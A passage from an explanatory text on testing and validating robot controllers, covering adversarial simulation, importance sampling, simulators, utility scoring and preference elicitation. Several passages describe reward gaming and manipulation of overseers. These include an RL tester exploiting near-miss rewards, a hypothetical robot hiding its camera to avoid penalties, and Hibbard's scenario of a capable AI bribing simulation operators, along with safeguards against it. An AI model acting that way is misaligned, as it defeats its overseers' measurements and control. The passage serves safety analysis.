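Most random deliveries are uneventful, so testers often choose the conditions deliberately. Coverage measures help them see what their tests have not reached. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) applied several such measures to a simulation of BERT2, a humanoid torso with arms that helps a person build a table. The person asks for a table leg, the robot holds one out, and the person says when they are ready. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling.

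The researchers recorded how many of the control program's 264 statements each test executed, and whether the test triggered the automatic check for each requirement. They also recorded which combinations of human and robot behaviour occurred, such as a bored person and a robot that discards the leg.

Random human actions rarely complete much of a handover, because it requires the right steps in the right order within time limits. The researchers therefore gave the simulated person beliefs, goals and plans, following the philosopher Michael Bratman's model of human reasoning. For example, the belief that two legs are needed triggers a plan to ask for them. A separate program chooses the beliefs, the simulated person acts on them, and the robot has to respond. This produces a test outline, and another program fills in details such as the angle of the head and the length of a pause.

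In 12 of the 138 tests made this way, the robot closed its hand while the person's hand was too close. The researchers also ran 30 random tests in which the person never asked for a leg. None of these triggered the check on hand closing, but only they covered a robot waiting for a request that never comes.

The simulated person had 38 possible beliefs, which can form 2^38 (about 275 billion) subsets. A follow-up, *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (2016), compared ways of choosing among these subsets. One was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. Here, the program earned rewards for triggering more of the agents' plans. The baseline was a random sequence of human commands, generated without beliefs.

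| Way of choosing tests | Tests | Tests in which all sensors showed the person ready | Tests in which the robot closed its hand too near the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs picked by hand | 138 | 91 | 12 |
| Beliefs picked at random | 100 | 7 | 10 |
| Beliefs picked by reinforcement learning | 134 | 24 | 11 |
| Random commands, no beliefs | 100 | 1 | 20 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning clearly did best on coverage, variety and automation, after about three hours of learning. But the random commands, which covered the least code, produced the most violations of the safety rule. This may be because a simulated person with a sensible plan keeps their hands where the programmers expected them. Coverage is useful for finding gaps in a set of tests, but it's a poor guide to how many faults the tests will find.

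### Searching for failures

Testers can choose tests better if they know how close the robot came to failing in each run. To measure this, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that change continuously. One such requirement is "the gripper comes within 5 centimetres of the cube in at most one second". A formula then gives each run a score, which is positive if the robot met the requirement and negative if it did not. The larger the margin, the further the score is from zero.

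After 50 evenly spread runs, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the score for situations nobody has tried, along with its own uncertainty. The next run goes to the situation x with the highest value of

α · (estimated error at x)² + (1 − α) · (variance at x),

where α shifts the balance between areas the model gets wrong and areas it knows little about. To estimate the error, the method leaves out each earlier run in turn, predicts it from the others, and assumes that neighbouring situations have similar errors.

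Innes and Ramamoorthy compared the adaptive method with random and evenly spread tests on three simulated tasks for a robot arm, using up to 200 runs. When the arm had to reach a cube, the adaptive method estimated the scores most accurately for most numbers of runs. After 50 runs, it had already captured the dead zone close to the robot's base. When the arm had to carry a cube of varying weight, the method did about as well as evenly spread tests, because the score jumped abruptly at the weights where the cube began to slip.

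The third task used a learned controller that knocks a puck to a target. The researchers lowered the table's friction, and the adaptive method needed 50 to 60 runs to catch up with evenly spread runs. The puck often slid off the far side, as they expected. They did not expect the failures in one corner on the near side, where the arm overshot and could not get behind the puck in time to correct it. The tasks varied only one or two quantities, far fewer than vary in a hospital corridor.

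Testers who only want to find failures can train a simulated opponent to cause them. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) does this for a mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory. Ceiling cameras track the robot and the workers, a controller predicts where people will walk, and a laser scanner triggers an emergency stop if someone comes too close. In the simulation, a reinforcement learning program controls a worker's walking speed and turning rate. It earns a large reward for a collision and a small one for being near the moving robot. Collisions do not count if the worker walks into a stationary robot or runs into a moving one from behind.

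Huck and colleagues varied the starting positions and the scanner's range, and allowed up to 20,000 walks per test. They counted more collisions with the better version of the program than with random walking in 24 of 27 configurations. One collision was possible because of a gap between the areas that the laser scanners cover. However, the program did not find many more types of collision than random walking did. The researchers distinguished nine types, and with the scanner switched on, neither learning nor random walking found all nine from any starting position.

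In the first version of the program, the worker stepped in front of the robot, triggered an emergency stop, moved away so that the robot restarted, and repeated this until time ran out. This behaviour arose because many near misses earned more reward than one collision. When the researchers rewarded only the most dangerous moment of each walk, the unintended behaviour disappeared and the tests ran 19 to 61 percent faster.

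The worst case may also be one the robot will hardly ever meet. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, give the example of a self-driving car for New York City. The car might swerve most wildly when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour, but its developers would learn more from hearing that it swerves a little when a pedestrian steps towards it. RoCUS samples situations that are likely in deployment and also produce a behaviour the tester has named:

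p(situation | behaviour) ∝ p(behaviour | situation) × p(situation).

The program gives each situation a score, which is the product of two factors. The first is high if the controller strongly shows the behaviour being tested for, and the second is how often the situation occurs in deployment. The behaviour can be anything the tester can measure in a run, such as jerky motion or passing close to obstacles. The program starts from one situation, changes it slightly and runs the controller in the new one. If the new situation has a higher score, the program moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. After thousands of such steps, the program has visited situations in proportion to their scores.

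Zhou and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that crosses an arena with random obstacles, and on a seven-joint arm that starts above a table and reaches for a point on either side under a T-shaped divider. In the arena, a learned controller mostly passed the obstacles on the left and stayed very close to them. The researchers traced the closeness to the example paths used in training. On the table, one hand-designed controller reached its target less than 15 percent of the time. In a sample of its most successful runs, the targets were all on the left. When the target was on the right, the robot's forearm or elbow tended to get stuck on the divider. The researchers report a drastic improvement after making the controller keep a larger distance, but they give no new success rate.

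An alternative to RoCUS is to run many random situations and keep the most extreme results. In the arena, the examples found this way became more alike as the researchers did more runs. RoCUS kept more variety, but it depends on knowing how often each situation occurs in deployment. For a hospital, someone would have to count how often the robot meets beds, stretchers and lost visitors.

### From chosen runs to a failure rate

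Huck and colleagues' simulated worker collided with the robot so often because they trained it to, so the share of its walks that end in a collision does not estimate how often real workers will collide with the robot. The rule of three also fails when testers choose which runs to do, because a series without failures in easy situations proves little about hard ones.

Testers can correct for their choices if they know how strongly they favoured each situation. Let π(x) be the probability of situation x in deployment, q(x) its probability in the tests, and F(x) the chance that the controller fails in it. Each run receives the weight π(x)/q(x), and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the number of runs. On average this gives the true rate, because q(x) cancels out:

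Σ q(x) · [π(x)/q(x)] · F(x) = Σ π(x) · F(x).

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose that 2 percent of real deliveries meet a bed in a narrow corridor, but the testers arrange such a meeting in half of their 1,000 runs. The robot fails in 50 of the 500 runs with a bed and in 1 of the 500 without. The raw failure rate is 5.1 percent. The runs with a bed have a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the others have a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, so the corrected estimate is

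(50 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96) / 1,000 ≈ 0.4 percent.

With unselected runs, the testers would have seen only about 20 beds and two blocked ones, so selecting runs gave them much more data about beds. But the single failure without a bed adds almost as much to the estimate as the other 50 failures combined. Without it, the estimate would have been 0.2 percent. Oversampling one danger leaves fewer runs for the dangers nobody thought of, so each of those runs has a large weight in the estimate.

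The correction requires a known π, and every situation that could cause a failure must have some chance of occurring in the tests. A reinforcement learning program changes its choices as it learns, and nobody knows how likely a real worker is to walk in the way it discovers. Its collisions are therefore useful for finding faults, but it is hard to estimate a collision rate from them. Badithela and colleagues mention that researchers have used importance sampling in simulation to support safety claims for a self-driving car. They add that the real distribution of situations is difficult to model, which can bias the guarantee.

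### When the simulator is wrong

All the searches described so far took place in simulation. Weighting the results can correct for which situations the testers chose, but not for errors in the simulator, such as a wheel that grips better than it does on a hospital floor. The difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on the real robot is called the reality gap. It comes from inaccurately simulated friction and contact forces, and from differences in lighting and texture. Learned controllers can be sensitive to visual differences that a person would ignore.

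Matching a physics simulator to the real robot's camera images can take experts months. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used the video generator Veo 2. They trained it further on robot recordings to predict what a robot's four cameras would see if the robot moved through a given series of poses. In a test, the controller chooses its next movements from the predicted images, the model predicts the images that would follow, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

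The team tested eight versions of a learned controller for a two-armed robot on five tasks and compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the predicted success rates ranked the versions correctly and correlated strongly with the real ones. The team then edited the first image of a scene to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or replace the object the robot had to handle, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best version of the controller, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and a new object most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

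The correlation of 0.86 comes from only four points, one for each kind of change. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7 percent of the time. The predicted success rates can also be wrong even when the correlation is high. If three controllers succeed in 50, 70 and 90 percent of real trials and the simulator predicts 20, 30 and 40 percent, the correlation is 1, but the predictions are 30 to 50 percentage points too low. The Veo simulator also predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It is therefore useful for choosing between versions of a controller, but much less useful for deciding whether the best one is good enough to deploy.

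The simulator was also less informative when the robot had to handle an unfamiliar object. All the controllers did badly, and they were hard to tell apart from the simulated results. The simulator also models contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was touching something else. Eight-second videos are also very short for a delivery robot, whose problem with a bed may take minutes to develop. The team's goals for later work include consistent videos of a minute or more.

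A learned simulator seems most useful for finding dangers that would be unsafe to stage. The team asked a controller to "grab the red block" with a person's hand in the way, and in the simulated video the gripper touched the hand. When asked to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, the controller closed it on the scissors. The same things happened when the team staged both scenes with real props. A false alarm from the simulator only leads to an unnecessary real test. But a simulator that adds objects that shouldn't be there can presumably also miss collisions, so a video without an accident is weak evidence of safety.

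### Real robots in many places

Real trials have no reality gap, but one laboratory can set up only a limited number of scenes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads the trials across seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator sets up any scene, makes up a task, and runs two controllers one after the other from nearly the same starting conditions, without knowing which controllers they are. The evaluator then scores each one's progress from 0 to 100, says which was better, and explains why.

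The method builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each controller an ability θ and assumes that A beats B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

An advantage of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance of winning. The basic model treats all comparisons alike, but you can't tell which controller is better from a task that is far too hard for both. Atreya and colleagues therefore added task difficulty to the model and allowed for controllers that are good at only some kinds of task.

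Researchers compared seven controllers in 612 pairings. To get a reference ranking, they also ran every controller on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. For the same number of runs, the pairings reproduced that ranking more accurately than the usual approach of testing at one site.

A ranking doesn't measure how often the top controller fails. The basic model depends only on the differences between the controllers' abilities, so if all seven became much worse by the same amount, their chances of beating one another would stay the same. The evaluators also chose tasks that interested them, and a hospital's tasks would be different.

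### Joining simulated and real runs

Badithela and colleagues use a few real runs to measure the simulator's error and many simulated runs to reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the simpler version of their method, the tester draws n situations from the deployment conditions and runs the controller in each of them twice, once in reality and once in a matching simulation. The tester then simulates N further situations. If Y is the real result and f the simulated one, the estimate of the real success rate is

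(average of f over the N further runs) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

The second term corrects for the simulator's average error. Suppose the robot succeeds in 30 of 50 real runs, 26 of the 50 matching simulations, and half of 2,000 further simulations. The correction is (30 − 26)/50, or 8 percentage points. Adding it to the 50 percent success rate in the further simulations gives an estimate of 58 percent.

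A simulator with the right average success rate can still be useless for this purpose, because the benefit depends on whether simulated and real results agree run by run. If they disagree in only the four runs that make up the difference, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 4 percentage points, compared with 7 for the real runs alone. But the totals would be the same with 20 disagreements, 12 in one direction and 8 in the other. The standard error would then be about 9 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator.

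Badithela and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals are valid for any finite number of runs and however bad the simulator is, as long as the situations are independent draws from the deployment conditions. A bad simulator only makes the intervals wider. In tests on two learned controllers for robot arms, one trained for a single task and one for several, the method needed 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials for a similarly precise result. In another example, the reality gap was so large that simulation brought no benefit over real trials alone.

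A saving of a quarter is welcome but fairly modest, given how easy simulated runs are to produce. It also applies to estimating average performance, which takes far fewer runs than estimating the rate of a rare failure. Suppose that millions of simulated deliveries and 50 matching real ones all go well. Only the 50 real runs could have revealed failures that the simulator cannot show, so by the rule of three, such failures could still occur in up to about 6 percent of deliveries. The tester would again need about 3 million real runs to lower this bound to one in a million, unless there is some other reason to believe that the simulator misses nothing.

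## Scoring a design by the expected desirability of its futures

A success rate records each test delivery only as good or bad, so an on-time delivery counts as a success whether the robot kept to the side of the corridor or made three patients press themselves against the wall. Developers can capture this difference by scoring each run on how desirable people find what happened in it, then comparing controllers by their average scores.

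### Calculating the score

The expected desirability of a controller is

J(c) = E[U(future) | controller c].

Here, c is one candidate controller, and "future" is one possible course of events up to the time limit. U is the desirability utility of that future, and E is the expected value, or probability-weighted average. The vertical bar means "given", so the probabilities are those that apply when c controls the robot. They depend on c because a fast robot and a slow one meet different people at the same corner, and people react to them differently.

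Nobody can list all the futures of a hospital robot, so developers have to estimate J(c) from a sample:

1. Describe the operating conditions as a probability distribution. For a hospital, this includes how often a corridor is clear, how often a bed is coming, and how often a lift is out of order.
2. Draw a situation from this distribution and run the controller from there in a simulator until the time limit. This produces one possible future. Do this n times.
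3. Give each future a desirability utility, using judgements from the people concerned.
4. Add up the n utilities and divide by n.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every candidate and compare the averages.

It helps to test all candidates in the same situations. Otherwise, one may look worse only because it happened to meet more beds. Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that random draws also tend to cover a range of conditions unevenly. Developers can spread the situations evenly instead, but they then have to weight each result by how often its situation occurs in deployment.

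For a small example, take two controllers for a corridor that is too narrow for a robot and a bed. One enters immediately and stops if something comes. The other first checks a ceiling camera and waits outside if a bed is near, which takes a little longer on every delivery. The utilities are invented:

| Situation | Share of deliveries | Enters immediately | Checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor clear | 80% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
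| Visitor in the way | 15% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Bed coming | 5% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| **Expected desirability** | | **0.855** | **0.833** |

The controller that enters immediately scores higher, although it blocks beds. If a bed came along in 10 percent of deliveries and the corridor was clear in 75 percent, the other controller would score higher, at 0.830 to 0.825. The better design therefore depends on how often beds use the corridor, and a ranking for one ward may be wrong for another.

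### Pass/fail tests and robots that maximise utility

Neither controller in the example ever hits anyone, so both would pass a collision test, which would give no reason to prefer either. A pass/fail test is the special case of the score in which U is 1 for every future that meets the requirement and 0 for all others, so that J(c) is the probability of passing.

A pass/fail test can be stricter than an average because it can reject a controller for a single collision, whereas many good deliveries can offset a collision in an average. An average also doesn't show which futures lowered it, so developers still need to look at individual runs. Zhou and colleagues consider inspecting them the purpose of sampling a robot's behaviour, since it helps people form an accurate mental model of what the robot does.

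The utility U is that of the people who evaluate the controller. The controller doesn't need to contain it or predict its own futures. Another approach is to build a utility into the machine and have it choose the actions with the highest expected utility. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024) proposes an explicit ethical goal function for self-driving cars, which researchers would build from moral attributes collected from society and refined over several rounds.

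Whether a robot maximises the utility U or is only scored by it matters when U contains a mistake. For example, if U subtracts points for each blocked bed that the robot's own camera records, a robot that maximises U may turn its camera to the wall to avoid losing points. A hand-written controller that is only scored by U does not choose its actions to raise the score, and evaluators can count the blocked beds in the simulator instead of relying on the camera. But choosing the top scorer among many designs brings back some of this problem, because the search may favour a design that happens to exploit the mistake.

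### Hibbard's simulated futures

In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), Hibbard proposed simulating AI designs so that their designers could inspect the futures the designs aim at. The proposal concerns AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence, and the designs it covers maximise a utility function.

At each step, the AI agent sends an action a to its environment and receives an observation o. The history h is the list of all actions and observations so far. A utility function u gives each history a number from 0 to 1, and a discount γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later steps count for less. The value v of a history is

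v(h) = u(h) + γ · max_a v(ha),

which is the utility now plus the discounted value of the best next action. The value of an action is

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao),

an average over the observations that might follow, weighted by the probabilities ρ that the agent predicts. If one action leads to a value of 0.9 with probability 0.8 and to 0.3 otherwise, its value is 0.78. The agent would prefer an action that certainly leads to 0.8.

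The predictions come from a model of the environment, which is a computer program q that includes chance. The system looks for the program that maximises

P(history | q) × 4^(−length of q in bits).

The first factor is higher for programs that make the observed history more likely. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The second factor penalises length, so an extra bit improves a program's score only if it makes the history more than four times as likely. Hibbard reports a proof that a finite computation can find the best program, but leaves finding a practical method to others.

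A separate program learns this model by watching people, and its only action is to report the model. The program has to observe actions to learn how they affect the world, so Hibbard has it watch many other AI agents, about as capable as humans, interact with people. He assumes these agents are safe, which seems to assume that much of the problem is already solved.

Designers then place the proposed AI in the simulated world and run the simulation many times. Since the simulation includes chance, they get a sample of possible futures. They can explore each future on a zoomable map, as in Google Earth, and calculate statistics about human wealth, health and intelligence.

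These futures show what the agent would try to bring about according to the learned model. Hibbard does not claim that they are accurate predictions, but they can still expose a bad goal. Calculating J(c) correctly also requires accurate probabilities, because they determine the weight of each future.

A very capable AI might try to influence the people who run the simulation, so Hibbard adds safeguards. The agent's utility depends only on the simulated world, which gives it no reason to change the real one for its own sake. It could still write a message into the simulation offering to work for the users if they alter the simulated world in its favour. To prevent this, its utility is zero for everything after the simulation ends, and nobody looks at the results until then, so the agent can't gain anything from the offer. Hibbard doesn't claim to have resolved these issues completely, and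 thinks the greatest risk is that users might be tempted to make the system act in the real world on their behalf.

Hibbard proposes sampling simulated futures and comparing designs, but he does not combine the futures into one desirability score. J(c) is a straightforward use of expected utility, and no particular paper seems to have introduced it as a method for validating robots. It also does not appear to come from van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, who proved the undecidability theorems. Their list *Joint Papers on Computation*, last changed in April 2025, includes no title about scoring robots by desirability.

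In their later essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Pathway to Our Future*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) restate their undecidability result, but think that convincing evidence of safety can probably be found for specific systems such as an automatic door or a self-driving car. They recommend that people and AI systems solve problems together, and that developers not build the next version of a system until the current one is clearly consistent with human values. The essay does not propose scoring designs by the expected desirability of their futures.

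### Why the undecidability theorem does not apply

The undecidability theorem concerns endless runs, but J(c) needs only runs up to a time limit. In Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model, every cycle ends in limited time even if the program jams, because the robot then outputs "nothing" and starts the next cycle. A simulator can therefore always finish a 20-minute run of any controller, including M(e), the robot from the proof that changes its behaviour if an unrelated calculation ever stops.

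Developers can also score an endless future if they discount it. Let r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on be the desirability of each step, between 0 and 1, and let

U(future) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. All the steps from step T onwards can add at most

0.99^T / (1 − 0.99) = 100 × 0.99^T.

This is less than 0.1 once T exceeds ln 0.001 / ln 0.99 ≈ 687.3. Events after step 688 can therefore change the score by less than 0.1 points out of 100, so a 688-step simulation gives the score of the endless future to within that margin.

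The argument depends on both the discount and the limits on each step's desirability. If harm could grow by 2 percent per step, it would still grow after a discount of 1 percent per step, and there would be no safe point at which to stop.

The theorem's difficulty returns if scores must be compared exactly. The version of M(e) that idles until its calculation stops and then does something undesirable has the same score as a permanently idle robot only if the calculation never stops. No algorithm can therefore decide for every e whether the two scores are equal. A developer can accept this limit, because a difference of less than 0.1 points out of 100 would hardly affect the choice between two designs.

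Discounting makes late failures almost disappear from the score. A robot that behaves perfectly until step 1,000 and terribly from then on loses only 0.004 of its 100 points. At ten decisions a second, the robot reaches step 688 after 69 seconds, before many deliveries have reached the lift. Developers therefore have to match the discount to the length of the task. At the same rate, γ would have to be about 0.99942 for everything after 20 minutes to count for a thousandth of the maximum.

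Some failures will happen after the simulation ends, whatever time limit the developers choose. A log file might fill the robot's memory after a month, or staff might stop stepping aside once they get used to the robot. To catch some of these problems, developers can start some simulations with worn wheels or a nearly full memory. They can also score the state in which each future ends, so that a robot loses points if it is parked in front of a fire door when the simulation stops at minute 20.

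Hibbard's utility-maximising agents may behave differently shortly before a time limit, because nothing after it counts. Hibbard therefore recommends running the simulation beyond the period of interest. If a controller does not maximise U, the evaluators' choice of end time does not affect its behaviour.

### A rare catastrophe

Suppose that controller A always scores 0.80. Controller B scores 0.90, but in one run out of 10,000 it knocks over a patient, who dies. If people rate this catastrophe −100, the score of B is

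J(B) = 0.9999 × 0.90 + 0.0001 × (−100) ≈ 0.890,

and B wins. For A to win, the rating u of the catastrophe must satisfy

0.9999 × 0.90 + 0.0001 × u < 0.80,

which means that u must be below about −999.

Rating a death at −100 means that about 1,000 deliveries that are each 0.1 better make up for it. Few people would accept this trade-off if it were stated outright, even though −100 looks severe on a scale where ordinary deliveries differ by tenths of a point. If a fleet of 24 robots made 20 deliveries each per day, B would kill a patient about every three weeks.

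The result is even worse if the lowest possible rating is 0, because the catastrophe then lowers B's score by only 0.00009 and B wins by almost the full 0.1. A 0–1 scale can still give the catastrophe its proper weight if all the other ratings are compressed. If a rating of −1,000 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, the ordinary scores of 0.80 and 0.90 become 0.9998 and 0.9999. Rescaling this way doesn't change the ranking, but the everyday differences between designs are now in the fourth decimal place.

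Even a suitable rating only helps if the catastrophe occurs in the sample. The chance that 10,000 runs of B contain none is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent. If people rate it −2,000, B's true score is 0.70, so A should win clearly. A developer who tests B with 10,000 runs will get one of these results:

| Catastrophes in 10,000 runs | Chance | Average score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.90 |
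| 1 | 37% | 0.70 |
| 2 or more | 26% | 0.50 or less |

More than a third of the time, the developer would choose B and have no sign that anything was wrong.

### How many runs the average needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far an average is likely to be from the true value. If n independent runs have utilities between a and b, the chance that their average is wrong by ε or more is at most

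2 · exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²).

Setting this to 5 percent and solving for n gives

n = (b − a)² · ln(40) / (2ε²).

On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of at most 0.01 requires 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. An error of at most 0.05 requires 738 runs.

These sample sizes do not depend on the number of possible futures or on whether the controller is a short program or a large neural network. A robot with 2^200 possible test runs needs no more sampled runs than a robot with a hundred. This is the method's main advantage over exhaustive testing. It is possible because a rare future can hardly change the average when scores are limited to a narrow range. For the same reason, the average reveals little about rare futures.

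The required number of runs, n, grows with the square of the scale's length. If the scale runs from −1,000 to 1, its length is 1,001, and the same precision requires about 18.5 billion runs. A simulator that completed 1,000 runs a second would need 214 days for each design.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it has to hold for every distribution of utilities on the scale. If developers knew that B caused a catastrophe rated −1,000 once in 10,000 runs, they could use the actual spread of its scores, and about 3.8 million runs would be enough. But they don't know this rate in advance. If they estimated the spread from 10,000 runs that contained no catastrophe, they would find no spread and conclude that they had tested more than enough.

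It therefore seems better to estimate everyday desirability and the catastrophe rate separately. About 18,000 ordinary runs can measure everyday desirability on a 0–1 scale. For the catastrophe rate, developers need other evidence, such as proofs about the robot's speed near people, or results from test runs that oversample dangerous situations, corrected for the oversampling.

### Hard limits and worst-tail averages

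Developers who separate the two can also set a hard limit. They choose the design with the highest J(c) among those that satisfy

P(catastrophe | c) ≤ p.

If p is one in a million, this limit excludes B no matter how anyone rates the catastrophe. Zhao and colleagues' simulated underwater robot chose its plans under a similar limit on mission failure.

With a limit, nobody has to state how many smooth deliveries make up for a death, though choosing p answers a similar question indirectly. A limit of zero would exclude every robot that moves among people. Any other limit can exclude a design that barely exceeds it. If the limit is one in a million, a design with a risk of 1.1 in a million is rejected even if its service is far better. Without other evidence, it takes about 3 million clean runs to show that a design meets that limit. For deaths and serious injuries, a hard limit still seems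 preferable to a single average, because convenience cannot compensate for exceeding it.

A worst-tail average is a compromise between the ordinary average and the worst case. It is the average utility of the worst fraction α of futures, and finance uses it under the name conditional value at risk, or CVaR. With α = 1 percent and a catastrophe rated −100, the worst 1 percent of B's futures consists of the catastrophes, which are 0.01 percent of all futures, and of ordinary deliveries that make up the other 0.99 percent. Their average is

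(0.0001 × (−100) + 0.0099 × 0.90) / 0.01 ≈ −0.11.

The worst 1 percent of A's futures averages 0.80, so A wins easily. A would win with any rating below about −9, whereas under the ordinary average the rating would have to be below about −999. But with α = 10 percent, B's worst-tail average is 0.799, and the two designs are practically tied. Developers have to choose α, and that choice may change which robot they select.

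A worst-tail average uses a fixed share of the runs, so more runs make the result more accurate without making it more extreme. But it cannot include a catastrophe that never happened in the tests. There is a 37 percent chance that 10,000 runs contain no catastrophe, and in that case the worst 100 runs of B average 0.90 and B again scores higher.

### Grading each requirement separately

Averaging single utilities hides conflicts between requirements. In *A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification in Design Exploration for Autonomous Robots*, Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2017) keep the requirements separate for longer. Their example is a home care robot that has to attend to its user from time to time. It should move slowly, so that a collision does little harm, but arrive quickly when the user needs it.

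"Slowly" has no exact boundary, so the researchers use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. They grade three requirements this way: a low risk of harmful collisions, a short time to reach the user, and a low battery threshold for returning to the charger. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A design with grades of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.03 therefore gets 0.03 overall, whereas the average, 0.61, would make the design look acceptable.

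A further requirement is that the robot should succeed in attending to its user as often as possible. To check this, the researchers modelled a home as a grid with a charging point. At each step, the user moves in one of four directions or stands still, each with a probability of 0.2. A design combines one of 6 speed limits, one of 10 time limits and one of 9 battery thresholds, giving 540 designs. For each design, the probabilistic model checker PRISM calculated the highest probability of success that any controller could achieve within the limits. This took between 10 seconds and one minute per design.

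A design is weaker than another if it permits everything the other does and more. Weakening a design can never reduce the best achievable probability of success or raise the grade. This ordering is partial, because many pairs of designs can't be compared this way. For example, a design with a speed limit of 3 and a time limit of 6 is stricter about speed but more lenient about time than one with limits of 4 and 5. J(c), by contrast, ranks every pair, even when the difference depends on a debatable number.

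Morse and colleagues then looked for the designs with the highest grade among those with at least a 90 percent probability of success. They tried two ways of grading speed, one strict and one more tolerant of collision risk, and three ways of grading time:

| Grading of speed | Grading of time | Best designs (time limit, speed limit, battery threshold) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Very fast | (5, 4, 4), (5, 4, 5) | 0.03 |
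| Tolerant | Very fast | (4, 5, 4), (4, 5, 5) | 0.14 |
| Strict or tolerant | Fast | (5, 4, 4), (5, 4, 5) | 0.50 |
| Strict or tolerant | Medium | (5, 4, 4), (6, 3, 4), (6, 4, 4) | 0.82 |

The grade of the best design varied from 0.03 to 0.82, depending on how the researchers graded speed and time, but the choice of design was much more stable. The design with a time limit of 5, a speed limit of 4 and a battery threshold of 4 was among the best for five of the six combinations. The very low grades mean that no design with at least a 90 percent probability of success comes close to satisfying people who want both a very fast response and a low risk of collision.

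The three designs in the last row have the same grade, probably because the battery threshold has the lowest grade in each. If so, lowering the speed limit doesn't improve a design's grade, although people in the home might care about it.

The grades also depend only on what a design permits. A robot that may drive at speed 4 gets the same grade whether it does so once a month or all day, whereas J(c) would depend on how often it does. PRISM calculated what the best possible controller could achieve, so a real controller may succeed less than 90 percent of the time. But developers can use the method before anyone has written a controller, when changing a speed limit takes almost no work. To estimate J(c), they need a finished controller, or at least a simulated one.

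## Where the desirability numbers come from

The utilities in the corridor example, such as 0.30 for a blocked bed, were invented. Real utilities have to come from people. They don't have such numbers in mind, but they can rate a future, choose between two futures, demonstrate the task, or correct the robot while it works. Developers can turn any of these into a utility, but each method requires a different assumption about the people.

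### Ratings, choices, demonstrations and corrections

With direct ratings, a nurse watches a simulated delivery and gives it, say, 6 out of 10. Averaging these ratings assumes that going from 2 to 3 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9, and that her 6 means the same as a patient's 6. A 10-point scale also has the same problem with catastrophes as a 0–1 scale: if a blocked bed gets a 1, a death can't score much lower.

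Many people find it easier to say which of two futures they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, which RoboArena used to rank controllers, also works for futures, with the utilities U(A) and U(B) replacing the abilities θ_A and θ_B. If people choose A 73 percent of the time, its utility is 1 higher than B's, and if they choose it 90 percent of the time, it is 2.2 higher. Software looks for the utilities that make the recorded choices most likely. The model assumes that only the difference in utility affects how consistently people choose, so if a nurse picks the better future 73 percent of the time instead of 90 because she is tired, the estimated difference will be less than half as large.

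Choices between two certain futures reveal little about how bad people consider a catastrophe. Suppose all 1,000 people asked prefer a blocked bed to a patient's death. A utility difference of 10 fits their answers almost as well as a difference of 1,000. But in the earlier comparison of controllers A and B, the better choice depended on whether people rated a death at −100 or below −999.

Gambles can narrow this down. A person who is indifferent between those two controllers when B kills a patient in 1 out of 10,000 runs in effect rates the death at about −999. If the person is indifferent only when the chance is 1 in a million, the implied rating is about −100,000. Von Neumann and Morgenstern based utility theory on such choices, but the method assumes that people can feel the difference between the two chances, which is doubtful. This is another reason to limit the probability of a catastrophe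 separately.

To demonstrate a route, a nurse might steer the robot through the ward by remote control. Inverse reinforcement learning then searches for a reward function that makes her route the best or nearly the best. A reward function assigns points to each state. The method assumes that she was trying to drive well and was able to. If she drove slowly only because the joystick was awkward, the learned reward function will favour slow driving. Even perfect demonstrations don't identify a single reward function, because infinitely many lead to the same best behaviour.

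Corrections take less effort, since people only act when something is wrong. But silence is hard to interpret. Software that treats it as approval will wrongly record approval from a nurse who was looking after a patient and didn't see the robot.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose using both sources to estimate how predictable a robot's movements are. People demonstrate or endorse the paths they would expect a robot to take to a known goal, and a statistical model learns how likely each path is. A second model estimates how likely people are to let a path proceed without intervening. The combined estimate is

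p(path) ∝ p_demonstrated(path) × P(no intervention | path).

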